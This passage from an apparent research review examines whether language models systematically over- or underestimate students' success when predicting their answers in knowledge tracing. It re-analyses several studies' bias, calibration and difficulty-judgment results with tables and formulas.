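The conclusion is less certain for the other three models. They missed 49% to 57% of wrong answers, but many of those were slips by students who got most of the block right, which even an experienced teacher would have trouble foreseeing. A tutor mainly needs to notice the student who fails seven problems out of ten, but the test included no more wrong answers from that student than from one who failed a single problem. The three models might therefore recognize struggling students more reliably than their accuracy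 on wrong answers suggests. Comparing each student's average prediction with their actual success rate would test this.

### Predicting the exact answer

Worden and colleagues also compared each model's predicted answer with what the student had chosen or typed. A tutor that predicts a student will ignore the denominator in the spice-mix problem and answer 27 could prepare an explanation of that mistake. The researchers describe predicting students' answers as hard but achievable for teachers, though they did not test teachers on these problems.

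| Model | All answers | Answers scored right | Answers scored wrong | Answers that were actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.3% | 72.6% | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.2% | 62.9% | 18.2% | 10.1% |
| Qwen Thinking | 38.5% | 57.6% | 18.3% | 12.9% |
| Qwen Instruct | 35.5% | 50.3% | 19.8% | 13.5% |

Llama has the best overall score and the worst score on real mistakes, because it usually writes the correct answer and most students in the sample did too. The models matched 39% to 50% of students' typed answers, which Worden and colleagues see as a sign of some real ability because random guessing would match almost none. But random guessing is too easy a comparison. A program that always printed the correct answer would match every answer scored right, at least 51.3% of the whole test sample, and none of the four models reached that figure.

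On single-choice questions, Qwen Instruct matched 47% of the answers scored wrong but only 32% of those scored right. This is weak evidence that it understands misconceptions, because many of these questions have only two options, so a model that predicts a wrong answer has only one to pick.

### Right answers that scored zero

The last two columns of the table differ because of a scoring rule. In ASSISTments' *Overview of Foundational ASSIST*, a student scores 1 only for a right answer on the first attempt, without asking for a hint or the solution. A student who takes a hint and then types 12 for the spice-mix problem scores 0. The models had to predict whether the student "will answer this specific problem correctly", but the prompt did not explain this rule, so a model could correctly predict that a student would enter the right answer and still be marked wrong.

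The exact-answer results allow an estimate of how often this happened. GPT-OSS matched 62.9% of the answers scored right and 10.1% of the answers that were actually wrong. Its 18.2% on everything scored wrong lies between the two because that group includes some right answers. If it matched right answers equally well with and without a hint, their share of the group is

$$\frac{18.2 - 10.1}{62.9 - 10.1} \approx 0.15$$

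The same calculation gives 16% for Llama, 17% for Qwen Instruct and 12% for Qwen Thinking. Roughly one "wrong" answer in seven was therefore a right answer that the student gave after getting help.

This explains only a small part of the missed failures. Even if GPT-OSS had predicted success on all of those answers, it would still have predicted success on about 49% of the answers that were wrong, and Llama on about 85%. The scoring rule has a larger effect on the average bias. If a right answer counted as a success with or without help, the natural success rate would be about 67% instead of 61.5%, and every model's bias would fall by about six points. Llama would still overestimate students by about 19 points, while the other three models would underestimate them.

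An AI tutor's designers have to decide which outcome to predict. If they want to know whether a student can work alone, they would want to count a request for help as a failure, as the dataset does, and the prompt should explain that rule.

### Longer histories

Giving the models more of a student's record did not improve their predictions. AUC stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 for every model, whether the prompt contained 50 earlier answers or 400. Worden and colleagues suggest that short histories may already contain all the useful information, or that the models may be unable to find patterns in long ones.

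The sampling rule may also explain the flat AUC, because a longer record mainly improves the estimate of a student's overall ability, which was almost useless in this test. The comparison also mixes different students, since only those who completed more than 400 problems could have a 400-problem history. The flat AUC doesn't show whether a longer record made the models more or less optimistic.

Only Llama improved at predicting exact answers, from 37% with short histories to 48% with long ones. Worden and colleagues doubt that it was learning how the students think, because it mostly wrote the correct answer anyway.

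These records do contain information that methods trained on student answers can use. In *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026) trained models on some students' answers for the four most practiced skills in FoundationalASSIST and tested them on other students. DKT reached an AUC of 0.81 on fill-in questions and 0.70 on multiple-choice questions with one right option, compared with 0.77 and 0.65 for Bayesian knowledge tracing. DKT's AUC rose from 0.64 on a student's first problem in a skill to 0.76 on the eighth, so even a few earlier answers on the same skill help considerably. A language model with 300 earlier answers in its prompt has to identify the few that involve the same skill.

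The gap between these figures and the language models' 0.51 to 0.56 exaggerates how much worse the language models are. The trained models' AUC was calculated from probabilities, while the language models' was calculated from predictions of 0 or 1. The trained models were also tested on the ordinary mix of answers, where knowing which student is answering helps a lot. A fair comparison would require running DKT on the same 27,715 answers as the language models and rounding its predictions to 0 or 1.

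## A Llama model before and after training on student records

Hooshyar and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, on students' answers from ASSISTments. The students got 59% of the answers right, but the model predicted that they would get 89% right. After fine-tuning on other students' records, it predicted 61%. The training removed nearly all of the average bias, but the model still predicted less well than DKT, the small neural network trained only on student answers. Fine-tuning also made Llama's estimates for individual students much more erratic.

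### The records and the prompt

The answers date from the 2009–2010 school year, about a decade before those in FoundationalASSIST. Hooshyar and colleagues kept only problems that involve a single skill, which left about 450,000 answers from 7,981 students. They used 80% of the students for training and 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested the models on the remaining 724 students. Those students gave 43,470 answers, and 25,506 of them (58.7%) were right. The researchers did not balance the test sample, so the results don't need the kind of correction that the FoundationalASSIST study required.

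The prompt gave only quiz numbers, skill names and results, not the text of any question, so a language model can't predict before fine-tuning whether quiz 3950 is easy or hard. Training on student records could teach it which numbers belong to hard problems. DKT received even less information, only the skill and the result.

Llama's predicted chance of success came from its scores for the digits 0 and 1, here $z_0$ and $z_1$. The usual conversion is

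$$p = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0} + e^{z_1}}$$

The researchers fine-tuned Llama by keeping its original weights fixed and training a small set of added weights, so that the model gave more probability to the digit matching each student's actual result. This took 198 hours on two high-end processors, while DKT trained in 51 seconds on a much weaker one.

### Predicted success before and after training

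| Model | AUC | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on right answers | Accuracy on wrong answers | Predicted success | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, zero-shot | 0.69 | 64% | 95% | 20% | 89% | 0.88 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 72% | 78% | 64% | 61% | 0.62 |
| DKT | 0.83 | 75% | 83% | 64% | 64% | 0.58 |

The paper's "High Performer" and "Low Performer" columns show accuracy on right and wrong answers, not on two groups of students. Weighting them by the base rate gives the overall accuracy, which confirms this. For zero-shot Llama, 0.587 × 0.95 + 0.413 × 0.20 is 0.64. Llama predicted that 80% of the wrong answers would be right, so its predicted success rate was 0.587 × 0.95 + 0.413 × 0.80, or 0.89. With each prediction counted as a yes or no, Llama's bias was +30 points before fine-tuning and +2 after, compared with +5 for DKT.

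In 1,000 such answers, 413 would be wrong. Zero-shot Llama would predict 83 of those failures and miss 330. The fine-tuned model and DKT would each predict 264, but the fine-tuned model would also predict failure on 129 correct answers, compared with 100 for DKT. A tutor that gave extra help whenever the fine-tuned model predicted failure would therefore waste about a third of that help.

### What a cutoff of 0.88 says about the probabilities

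Some of the 30 points could come from rounding at 0.5, which pushes an uncertain model's predictions toward the more common outcome. The last column of the table helps separate this effect from inflated probabilities. Hooshyar and colleagues searched for the cutoff that maximized each model's Youden's J, which is the accuracy on right answers plus the accuracy on wrong answers, minus one.

Collell, Prelec and Patil (2016) prove in *Reviving Threshold-Moving* that this best cutoff equals the base rate if a model's probabilities are the true ones. When the cutoff drops slightly, a few more answers count as predicted successes. If a share $q$ of those answers are right and the base rate is $b$, the accuracy on right answers rises in proportion to $q/b$, and the accuracy on wrong answers falls in proportion to $(1-q)/(1-b)$. These changes balance when $q = b$, so the best cutoff is the score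 at which students succeed exactly as often as the base rate. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) found the same pattern in experiments with base rates between 5% and 50%.

The cutoffs for DKT (0.58) and fine-tuned Llama (0.62) are close to the base rate of 0.587. Zero-shot Llama's is 0.88, so when the untrained model gave a student an 88% chance of success, the real chance was about 59%. Rounding can't explain this, because the cutoff was found using unrounded probabilities. The cutoff shows the inflation at only one point, though, and the paper does not report the average probability, so the exact mean bias is unknown.

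A rough calculation can estimate how much rounding and inflated probabilities each contributed. Suppose a model's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. A calibrated model with zero-shot Llama's AUC of 0.69 would then predict success on about 70% of these answers after rounding. Rounding would account for about 12 of the 30 points and inflated probabilities for the other 18. The same calculation gives predicted success rates of 65% for the fine-tuned model and 62% for DKT, close to their actual predicted rates of 61% and 64%.

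The inflation may have little to do with students, because language models can prefer one answer symbol over another regardless of what it stands for. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) asked models true-or-false questions with A and B as the possible answers, then swapped the meanings of the two letters. The swap changed the probability that Llama 3.1 8B gave to the same answer by an average of 20 points. Hooshyar and colleagues probably used this model, since their download link leads to version 3.1. They do not report a test with 0 and 1 swapped, so part of the apparent optimism could be a preference for the digit 1, which fine-tuning would also remove.

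The best cutoff by this measure isn't necessarily the best one for a tutor. Smits (2010) shows in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that the measure weights the two kinds of error in a ratio that depends on the base rate. In this dataset, a missed failure counts as 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Designers who think missing a struggling student is much worse than offering unneeded help would choose a higher cutoff.

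### Estimates that moved the wrong way

A tutor updates its estimate after every answer, so Hooshyar and colleagues also measured how the predictions changed over time. Let $P_t$ be the predicted chance of success on a student's $t$-th attempt at a skill, out of $T$ attempts. **Volatility** is the average size of the change from one attempt to the next:

$$\text{volatility} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} |P_t - P_{t-1}|$$

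**Inconsistency** is the share of changes $\Delta P_t = P_t - P_{t-1}$ that contradict the student's answer, by falling after a right answer or rising after a wrong one:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\#\{t : \Delta P_t \text{ has the wrong sign}\}}{T-1}$$

Suppose a model predicts 0.60, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.80 on four attempts, and the student gets the first two right and the third wrong. The predictions change by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15, so the volatility is 0.10. The first change is in the right direction, but the second is a fall after a right answer and the third is a rise after a wrong one, so the inconsistency is two thirds.

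| Model | Volatility | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, zero-shot | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| DKT | 0.11 | 0.41 |

Half of zero-shot Llama's updates went in the wrong direction, which is the rate expected by chance. Its AUC of 0.69 is still well above chance, probably because AUC also compares different students and skills. A model can give higher predictions to students with many past right answers and still update in the wrong direction after the latest answer. The paper does not report how many of the wrong updates were increases after a wrong answer, so the inconsistency figure doesn't show whether the updates added to the optimism.

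Hooshyar and colleagues describe DKT's updates as stable and "directionally correct", but 41% of them went the wrong way. Some of those may have been reasonable, since a student can fail at related skills between two attempts at the same one. But Yeung and Yeung (2018), in *Addressing Two Problems in Deep Knowledge Tracing via Prediction-Consistent Regularization*, trace the problem to DKT's training, which checks only the prediction for the next exercise. If students usually go from ordering decimals to ordering fractions, a wrong answer on decimals teaches the network to expect a wrong answer on fractions, and nothing stops its estimate for decimals from rising. Yeung and Yeung added a penalty for predictions that contradict the answer just given and another for sudden jumps in predictions. On ASSISTments data from 2009, wrong-way updates fell from about 35% to 28%, and the AUC stayed at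 0.82.

The direction of Llama's updates made slightly more sense after fine-tuning, but their size more than doubled. Its estimates changed by an average of 29 points between two attempts at a skill, enough to move a student from well below a mastery threshold to above it after one answer. One student correctly answered three problems in a row on multiplying and dividing integers. The fine-tuned model's estimate rose after the first, dropped to 50% after the second and rose to 85% after the third. Over the 45 answers in this student's record, the researchers counted 19 inconsistent estimates from the fine-tuned model and 9 from DKT. DKT did better than usual on this student, as its average inconsistency across the whole test set was about twice as high.

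### Errors early in a student's record

A tutor knows least about a student at the start, when a wrong estimate can delay help or trigger help the student doesn't need. Hooshyar and colleagues divided each record into early, middle and late parts and calculated each model's share of wrong predictions in each part, using that model's best cutoff. They separated "stable" students, whose results changed between right and wrong at most once, from "switching" students, whose results changed more often.

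| Model | Switching: early | Switching: middle | Switching: late | Stable: early | Stable: middle | Stable: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, zero-shot | 41% | 40% | 38% | 39% | 29% | 25% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 33% | 33% | 34% | 36% | 18% | 25% |
| DKT | 31% | 30% | 27% | 30% | 15% | 12% |

DKT had the lowest error rate throughout, but early on it led the fine-tuned model by only two percentage points for switching students and six for stable ones. The gap was larger later because DKT became more accurate as each record grew, while the fine-tuned model got slightly worse for switching students. For stable students, the fine-tuned model did well in the middle of the record and then got much worse. A program that always predicted the same result as last time would make at most one mistake per stable student after the first answer. The fine-tuned model's 25% error rate late in these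 students' records therefore suggests that it often failed to use the most obvious pattern in the history.

These error rates count both overestimates and underestimates. They show that early predictions were unreliable, but not that the models were most optimistic at the start.

### Fine-tuning on other students' answers

Hooshyar and colleagues tested one small model on one old dataset, and they acknowledge both limits. Students succeeded about as often in the training data (58.2%) as in the test data (58.7%). A model that has learned to predict success at this rate could still greatly overestimate students in a class like the chemistry sessions, where they got only 36% of their attempts right.

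Two other studies fine-tuned Llama models and supplied the text of the questions. Norris, Gal and Bulathwela (2025), in *Next Token Knowledge Tracing*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on multiple-choice mathematics answers from the learning platform Eedi. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on 512,000 answers from an online learning platform. Neither paper reports how often its model predicted success, but the figure follows from the error rate $e$ and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. With $b$ for the base rate,

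$$\text{predicted success rate} = \frac{e}{1 - F_1} - b$$

For Norris and colleagues' fine-tuned model, this is 0.211/0.148 − 0.632, or about 0.80. Bhattacharyya and colleagues average the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, so the calculation is slightly longer.

| Study | Actual success | Llama, zero-shot | Llama, fine-tuned | DKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooshyar and colleagues | 59% | 89% | 61% | 64% |
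| Norris and colleagues | 63% | 66% | 80% | 100% |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | 67% | – | 87% | 78% |

The dash is there because the untrained one-billion-parameter model often did not answer in the required format.

In the study by Norris and colleagues, fine-tuning increased predicted success from 66% to 80%, the opposite of its effect on Llama 3 8B. It also made the model better at ranking answers, raising its AUC from 0.76 to 0.90. Rounding probably does not explain the increase, because a calibrated model with that AUC would predict success on only about 66% of answers, by the bell-curve calculation above. This result suggests that fine-tuning does not always pull the average probability toward the base rate, although it should. Rounding could explain much of the gap for the model that Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained, because its accuracy was only 71.0%, and always predicting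 success would have scored 66.5%.

The studies also disagree about whether a fine-tuned language model can match DKT. Norris and colleagues' model did much better when it was given the text of the questions. Its AUC was 0.77 with question numbers only, 0.85 with concept names and 0.90 with the full text. Llama 3 8B may therefore have trailed DKT partly because its prompt had no question text. But Norris and colleagues' DKT baseline predicted success on every answer, which suggests it was poorly calibrated, although its AUC was 0.73. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also gave their fine-tuned model the question text, and it was still slightly less accurate than DKT, at 71.0% against 71.8%.

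## Models that err in opposite directions on the same students

Bhattacharyya and colleagues, whose fine-tuned Llama fell just short of DKT, also tested language models that had no training on student records. They gave these models the same prompt and tested them on answers from the same group of students. GPT-4o-mini predicted success much less often than the students succeeded, while Qwen2.5-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite predicted it much more often.

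### The Eedi comparison

Three of the paper's four authors work at Eedi, and the answers presumably come from Eedi's own platform. The test group had 1,600 students with 50 answers each. Each student's first ten answers served only as history, which left 64,000 for the models to predict. Students got 66.5% of those right.

For each question the student had already answered, the prompt gave the text, the answer options, the skill tested, and whether the student got it right. The model then had to predict whether the student would get a new question right, answering only "Yes" or "No". GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B date from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 2025. All three were small, cheap models even at release.

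The researchers compared the language models with three knowledge-tracing models, DKT, SAKT and SemKT, which were trained on 12,800 other students and cost far less to run. SAKT looks back over a student's whole record and gives more weight to the earlier answers that matter most for the next question. SemKT, which Eedi built, also uses the text of the questions and descriptions of common misconceptions.

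The paper reports accuracy and macro F1. The F1 score for right answers combines precision (the share of predicted right answers that were actually right) with recall (the share of actual right answers that the model predicted). Macro F1 averages this score with the same score for wrong answers, so a model that ignores the rarer outcome gets a low score. A program that always predicts "correct" would have an accuracy of 66.5% here, but its F1 would be 0.80 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, for a macro F1 of 0.40. Tossing a coin would have a lower accuracy, 50%, but a higher macro F1, about 0.49.

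### How often each model predicted success

Neither measure gives the direction of a model's errors, but together with the base rate they determine it. Let $b$ be the base rate, $s$ the share of answers for which the model predicted success, and $e$ its error rate. The sum $b + s$ counts every correctly predicted success twice and every error once, so the two F1 scores are

$$F_{\text{right}} = 1 - \frac{e}{b+s} \qquad F_{\text{wrong}} = 1 - \frac{e}{2-b-s}$$

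Their average is the macro F1, here $M$:

$$M = 1 - \frac{e}{(b+s)(2-b-s)}$$

Solving for $s$ gives

$$s = 1 - b \pm \sqrt{1 - \frac{e}{1-M}}$$

For GPT-4o-mini, $e$ is 0.414 and $M$ is 0.579, so the square root is 0.129 and $s$ is 0.335 + 0.129, or 0.46. The minus sign would give 0.21, which is impossible because the model's correct predictions of success would then outnumber all its predictions of success. For the other models in the table, the minus sign gives a negative share.

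In the table below, the seven models' accuracy and macro F1 come from the paper, and the other columns are calculated with the formula.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Predicted success | Mean bias | Accuracy on right answers | Accuracy on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemKT | 72.8% | 0.674 | 74% | +8 | 85% | 48% |
| SAKT | 72.7% | 0.669 | 75% | +9 | 86% | 46% |
| DKT | 71.8% | 0.650 | 78% | +11 | 87% | 41% |
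| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 71.0% | 0.592 | 87% | +21 | 94% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5% | 0.527 | 88% | +21 | 91% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6% | 0.533 | 83% | +16 | 86% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 0.579 | 46% | −20 | 54% | 68% |
| Always predicting "correct" | 66.5% | 0.40 | 100% | +34 | 100% | 0% |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues write that the language models failed to infer that students get most answers right. That is true of GPT-4o-mini, which predicted that fewer than half of the answers would be correct even though it was given at least ten of each student's earlier results. But that failure can't explain the errors of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemini, which predicted correct answers more often than students gave them.

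Gemini's figures are the least certain. Daily request limits restricted the researchers to 200 students, and the calculation assumes that those students also got 66.5% of their answers right. For each percentage point their true rate was above that, Gemini's bias would be two points lower. If they got 70% right, the bias would be +14 instead of +21.

The table leaves out the untrained Llama 1B, whose replies often didn't follow the required format. Its accuracy was 33.5% and its macro F1 was 0.251, the same as predicting "incorrect" every time. Its apparent pessimism of 66 points is probably an artifact, because the researchers counted unusable replies as "incorrect" predictions.

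### GPT-4o-mini's pessimism

GPT-4o-mini had the lowest accuracy of the models in the table, but it was better than Gemini and Qwen2.5-7B at separating students' right answers from their wrong ones. It predicted success on 54% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, a gap of 22 points. The gap was 9 points for both Gemini and Qwen2.5-7B. Gemini was more accurate overall because it usually predicted the more common outcome.

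Of 1,000 such answers, 335 would be wrong. GPT-4o-mini would predict about 230 of those failures, compared with 160 for SemKT and 60 for Gemini. It would also predict failure on about 310 of the 665 right answers, compared with 100 for SemKT and 60 for Gemini. A tutor that relied on GPT-4o-mini would overlook fewer struggling students but would make many others practice skills they already had.

Part of this pessimism may come from a tendency to answer "No" rather than from a low estimate of students' ability. GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family, has shown this tendency, and GPT-4.1 may have it too. One test would be to ask GPT-4o-mini whether each student would get the question *wrong*. If it still mostly answered "No", the tendency would be the cause.

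### How much optimism a forced yes or no can create

SemKT's results give a rough idea of how much the yes-or-no format alone can distort the average. The success rate in its training data was 65.8%, almost the same as in the test data, so its average probability was probably close to the true success rate. Yet it predicted success on 74% of the answers, which makes it look 8 points too optimistic. DKT and SAKT look 11 and 9 points too optimistic.

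Rounding is enough to explain these figures. The bell-curve calculation used earlier for Llama 3 8B suggests that if a calibrated model separated right from wrong answers as well as SemKT does, it would predict success on about 78% of all answers after its probabilities were rounded at 0.5.

By the same calculation, a calibrated model with as little information as Gemini had would predict success on about 95% of the answers, whereas Gemini predicted it on 88%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the calibrated figure is about 98% and the actual one was 83%. If the two models gave whichever reply they assigned the higher probability, their biases of +21 and +16 don't show that their underlying estimates of the students' success were too high. Those estimates may even have been too low.

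However, rounding makes GPT-4o-mini's result more striking. A calibrated model with the same information would have predicted success on about 90% of the answers, so the format should have made GPT-4o-mini look optimistic, but it predicted success on only 46%.

### Tests of newer models

As of early December 2026, no published test appears to show whether the GPT-5, GPT-6, Claude, Gemini 3 or Gemini 4 models overestimate or underestimate real students when predicting their next answers. A few closely related studies use somewhat older models, report only how often predictions are right, or ask the model to play the student.

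The dissertation *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked two OpenAI models from April 2025 for the probability that real students would answer questions correctly. The models were o3, which reasons before it answers, and GPT-4.1-mini. Each prompt contained the student's earlier questions and results, and the test covered ten students from each of three older ASSISTments datasets. On 338 answers from one dataset, o3 reached an AUC of 0.61. GPT-4.1-mini reached 0.63 and 0.64 on about 1,050 answers from each of the other two.

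Those results show some ability to rank answers, but not whether the errors lean toward "correct" or "incorrect". The study used equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each student and left calibration for later work. The reported accuracies of 57% to 62% don't reveal the direction either, because on such a sample a lean toward "correct" lowers accuracy about as much as an equal lean toward "incorrect".

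The models' written explanations show that a model could give a high estimate on little evidence. One student had answered two questions on adding and subtracting integers, both correctly. GPT-4.1-mini treated this as a sign of mastery and gave a 95% chance of success on the next question. In a similar case, o3 gave a lower estimate, 85%, because it had seen only two answers on the skill and the student had got only three out of five right overall. Both students answered correctly, but these examples come from the models' most confident correct predictions, so they don't show how often such confident predictions were wrong.

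*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the newer GPT-5.4 could pick the answer option that each of 15 students from FoundationalASSIST had chosen. It matched 61% of the answers, compared with 51% for GPT-4o and 64% for small models trained on student records. GPT-5.4 may have done better than GPT-4o because it solves more of the problems correctly, not because it understands students better. Students in the full dataset got between 62% and 71% of questions right, depending on the format. If these 15 students were typical, a program that always chose the right answer would do about as well as GPT-5.4.

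Tutoring conversations gave similar results. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, had models write the student's next message in real conversations where Eedi students worked through a problem with a human tutor. When the tutor had asked a question, GPT-5 mini's reply matched the real student's in correctness 59% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did about as well. When the real student made a mistake, GPT-5 mini made the same one in less than 1% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for small Llama models fine-tuned on such conversations. The simulated students may have rarely made mistakes, or they may have made different ones.

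The clearest overestimates by newer models come from role-play. On the Norwegian reading test in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, GPT-5.4 scored 97% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 98.5%, almost 30 points above the real students, even though the prompt warned that the student might not always answer correctly. But the models answered the questions themselves, without any student's record, and GPT-5.4 might give a much lower figure if asked what share of fifth-graders would succeed.

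### A general pull toward success, or a default guess?

Language models may all tend to predict success, perhaps because they were trained on so many worked solutions. Alternatively, each model may have its own default estimate of how often students succeed and adjust it only slightly for each student. That estimate would look optimistic in a class that does badly and pessimistic in one that does well.

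The formula for mean bias in the opening section makes it possible to compare default guesses across datasets. With yes-or-no predictions, $m_1$ is the share of right answers for which the model predicted success, and $m_0$ is the same share for wrong answers. The bias is zero when the students' success rate equals

$$b^{*} = \frac{m_0}{1-(m_1-m_0)}$$

If the model's accuracy on right and wrong answers stayed the same in other classes, it would overestimate students whose success rate is below this break-even rate and underestimate those above it.

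| Model | Test | Actual success | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Eedi | 66.5% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1, short prompt | chemistry | 36% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | FoundationalASSIST | 51% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1, long prompt | chemistry | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | FoundationalASSIST | 51% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | FoundationalASSIST | 51% | 64% |
| WizardLM-2, long prompt | chemistry | 36% | 73% |
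| Qwen2.5-7B | Eedi | 66.5% | 84% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | FoundationalASSIST | 51% | 86% |
| WizardLM-2, short prompt | chemistry | 36% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Eedi | 66.5% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | ASSISTments 2009 | 59% | 94% |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 with the short prompt have almost the same break-even rate, although GPT-4o-mini looked 20 points too pessimistic and GPT-4.1 looked 6 points too optimistic. Most of that gap comes from differences between the students. If GPT-4o-mini had the same accuracies on the chemistry students as on Eedi, it would have overestimated them by about 4 points.

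In a class that gets two thirds of its answers right, six of the twelve rows would show overestimates and six would show underestimates. A tendency to predict correct answers that affected every model equally could not produce this spread, or the 42-point gap between GPT-4o-mini and Gemini in the Eedi comparison. The models may still share a weaker tendency of this kind, because ten of the twelve break-even rates are above 50%. But those rates could also reflect a sensible guess, since students get most answers right in most school datasets.

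The default guess also depends on the answer format, as Borchers and colleagues found with GPT-4.1. So a direct test would give one model the same prompt for several classes with very different success rates. If the model relies on a default guess, its bias should fall by almost one point for each point the success rate rises. If it has a constant bias toward predicting success, it should overestimate strong and weak classes by about the same amount.

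## Whether knowing the answer makes a model misjudge what students find hard

Language models learn from textbooks, worked solutions and other text in which experts get things right, and the stronger models can solve most school mathematics problems. A popular explanation for their optimism is what psychologists call the curse of knowledge, in which models assume that problems they solve easily are easy for students too. If this is the cause, models that solve more problems should judge difficulty less accurately, and each model should underestimate difficulty mainly on problems it can solve. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation by asking models how hard questions are, which is simpler than predicting one student's next answer.

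### How well people judge difficulty

Teachers make similar mistakes. Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *An Investigation of Teachers' Beliefs of Students' Algebra Development*, asked 105 mathematics teachers to rank problems by how hard students would find them. Some were story problems, such as finding the hourly wage of a waiter who works six hours, gets $66 in tips and takes home $81.90. Others gave the same problem as an equation, 6x + 66 = 81.90. The teachers tended to expect the equations to be easier. But when Koedinger and Nathan tested high school students, the students solved about two thirds of the story problems and only about 40% of the equations. They often solved the story problems by working backward, without any algebra. High school teachers, who had the most training in mathematics, made the worst predictions, and middle school teachers made the best.

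*Expert Blind Spot Among Preservice Teachers* (Nathan and Petrosino, 2003) found the same pattern among 48 trainee teachers. Those who had studied more advanced mathematics were more likely to believe that students must master equations before they can solve story problems. But neither study shows that being good at mathematics causes the error. People with more mathematical training have also spent more time with textbooks that teach equations first, and Nathan and Koedinger thought textbooks reinforced the belief.

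Working with one student at a time doesn't remove the problem. In *Can Tutors Monitor Students' Understanding Accurately?* (2004), Chi, Siler and Jeong studied eleven tutors who each taught one eighth-grader about the circulatory system. The tutors had some idea of how much of the correct account their student understood, but they were very poor at describing their student's incorrect one. A student might think that blood goes from the heart to the body and back without a separate trip through the lungs.

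Teachers who have known their students for months do better at judging overall achievement. Hoge and Coladarci (1989) reviewed 16 studies and found a median correlation of 0.66 between teachers' judgments and students' test results. Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller (2012) found an average of 0.63 across 75 studies. Individual questions are harder to judge. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty*, had 26 teachers estimate how their own students would do on each question of a district science test. The estimates were not very accurate for the whole group, and worse for students on the borderline of passing.

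These results are only a rough baseline for language models, because none of the model studies below had teachers rate the same questions.

### Whether better problem solvers are worse judges

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 models rate the difficulty of about 4,200 exam questions. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. Results from real test-takers supplied the true difficulty. The same models then answered the questions, so each has a score for how well it rated difficulty and another for how well it answered.

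Spearman's rank correlation measures how well each model judged difficulty. It is 1 if the model ranks the questions in the same order as the students' results, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table below shows results for eight of the models, averaged over the four exams.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Rank correlation with difficulty for students |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43% | 0.04 |
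| Phi-3 | 69% | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 0.34 |

Li and colleagues emphasize that GPT-5 solved more questions than GPT-4.1 but judged their difficulty less accurately. Across all 21 models, though, those that solved more questions tended to judge difficulty much better, with a correlation of 0.90. This is the opposite of what the curse of knowledge predicts. Much of the correlation comes from old, weak models that were bad at both tasks. Among the nine models that answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, it drops to about 0.17. Solving ability therefore seems to help up to a point and then make little difference.

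GPT-5 did worst on SAT mathematics, where its rank correlation was 0.25. This is unlikely to be because it solved the problems too easily, since QwQ-32B solved slightly more of them (95% against 92%) and reached 0.52.

If a model judged difficulty by how easily it could solve a question, it would rate the questions it got wrong as harder than those it got right. Li and colleagues paired questions each model got wrong with questions it got right, and calculated how often it rated the one it got wrong as harder. The average was 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and GPT-5 had the highest figure at 67%. The ratings therefore had little to do with the model's own success. Li and colleagues see this as a lack of self-knowledge, but it is also evidence against the idea that models judge how hard a question is for students by how easily they can solve it themselves.

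The prompt for rating difficulty included the correct answer, which weakens this evidence. Even a model that couldn't solve a question had the answer when rating it, so the curse of knowledge may have affected every model to the same extent. The researchers did not repeat the ratings with the answer removed, which would have tested the explanation directly.

Models and students find different questions hard. At least 90% of the models solved 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, and 32% of the SAT mathematics questions in the hardest third. Li and colleagues also used the models' right and wrong answers to estimate how hard each question was for models. These estimates had rank correlations of 0.13 to 0.39 with difficulty for students, depending on the exam. They were about as good as the average model's ratings but worse than the best models' ratings.

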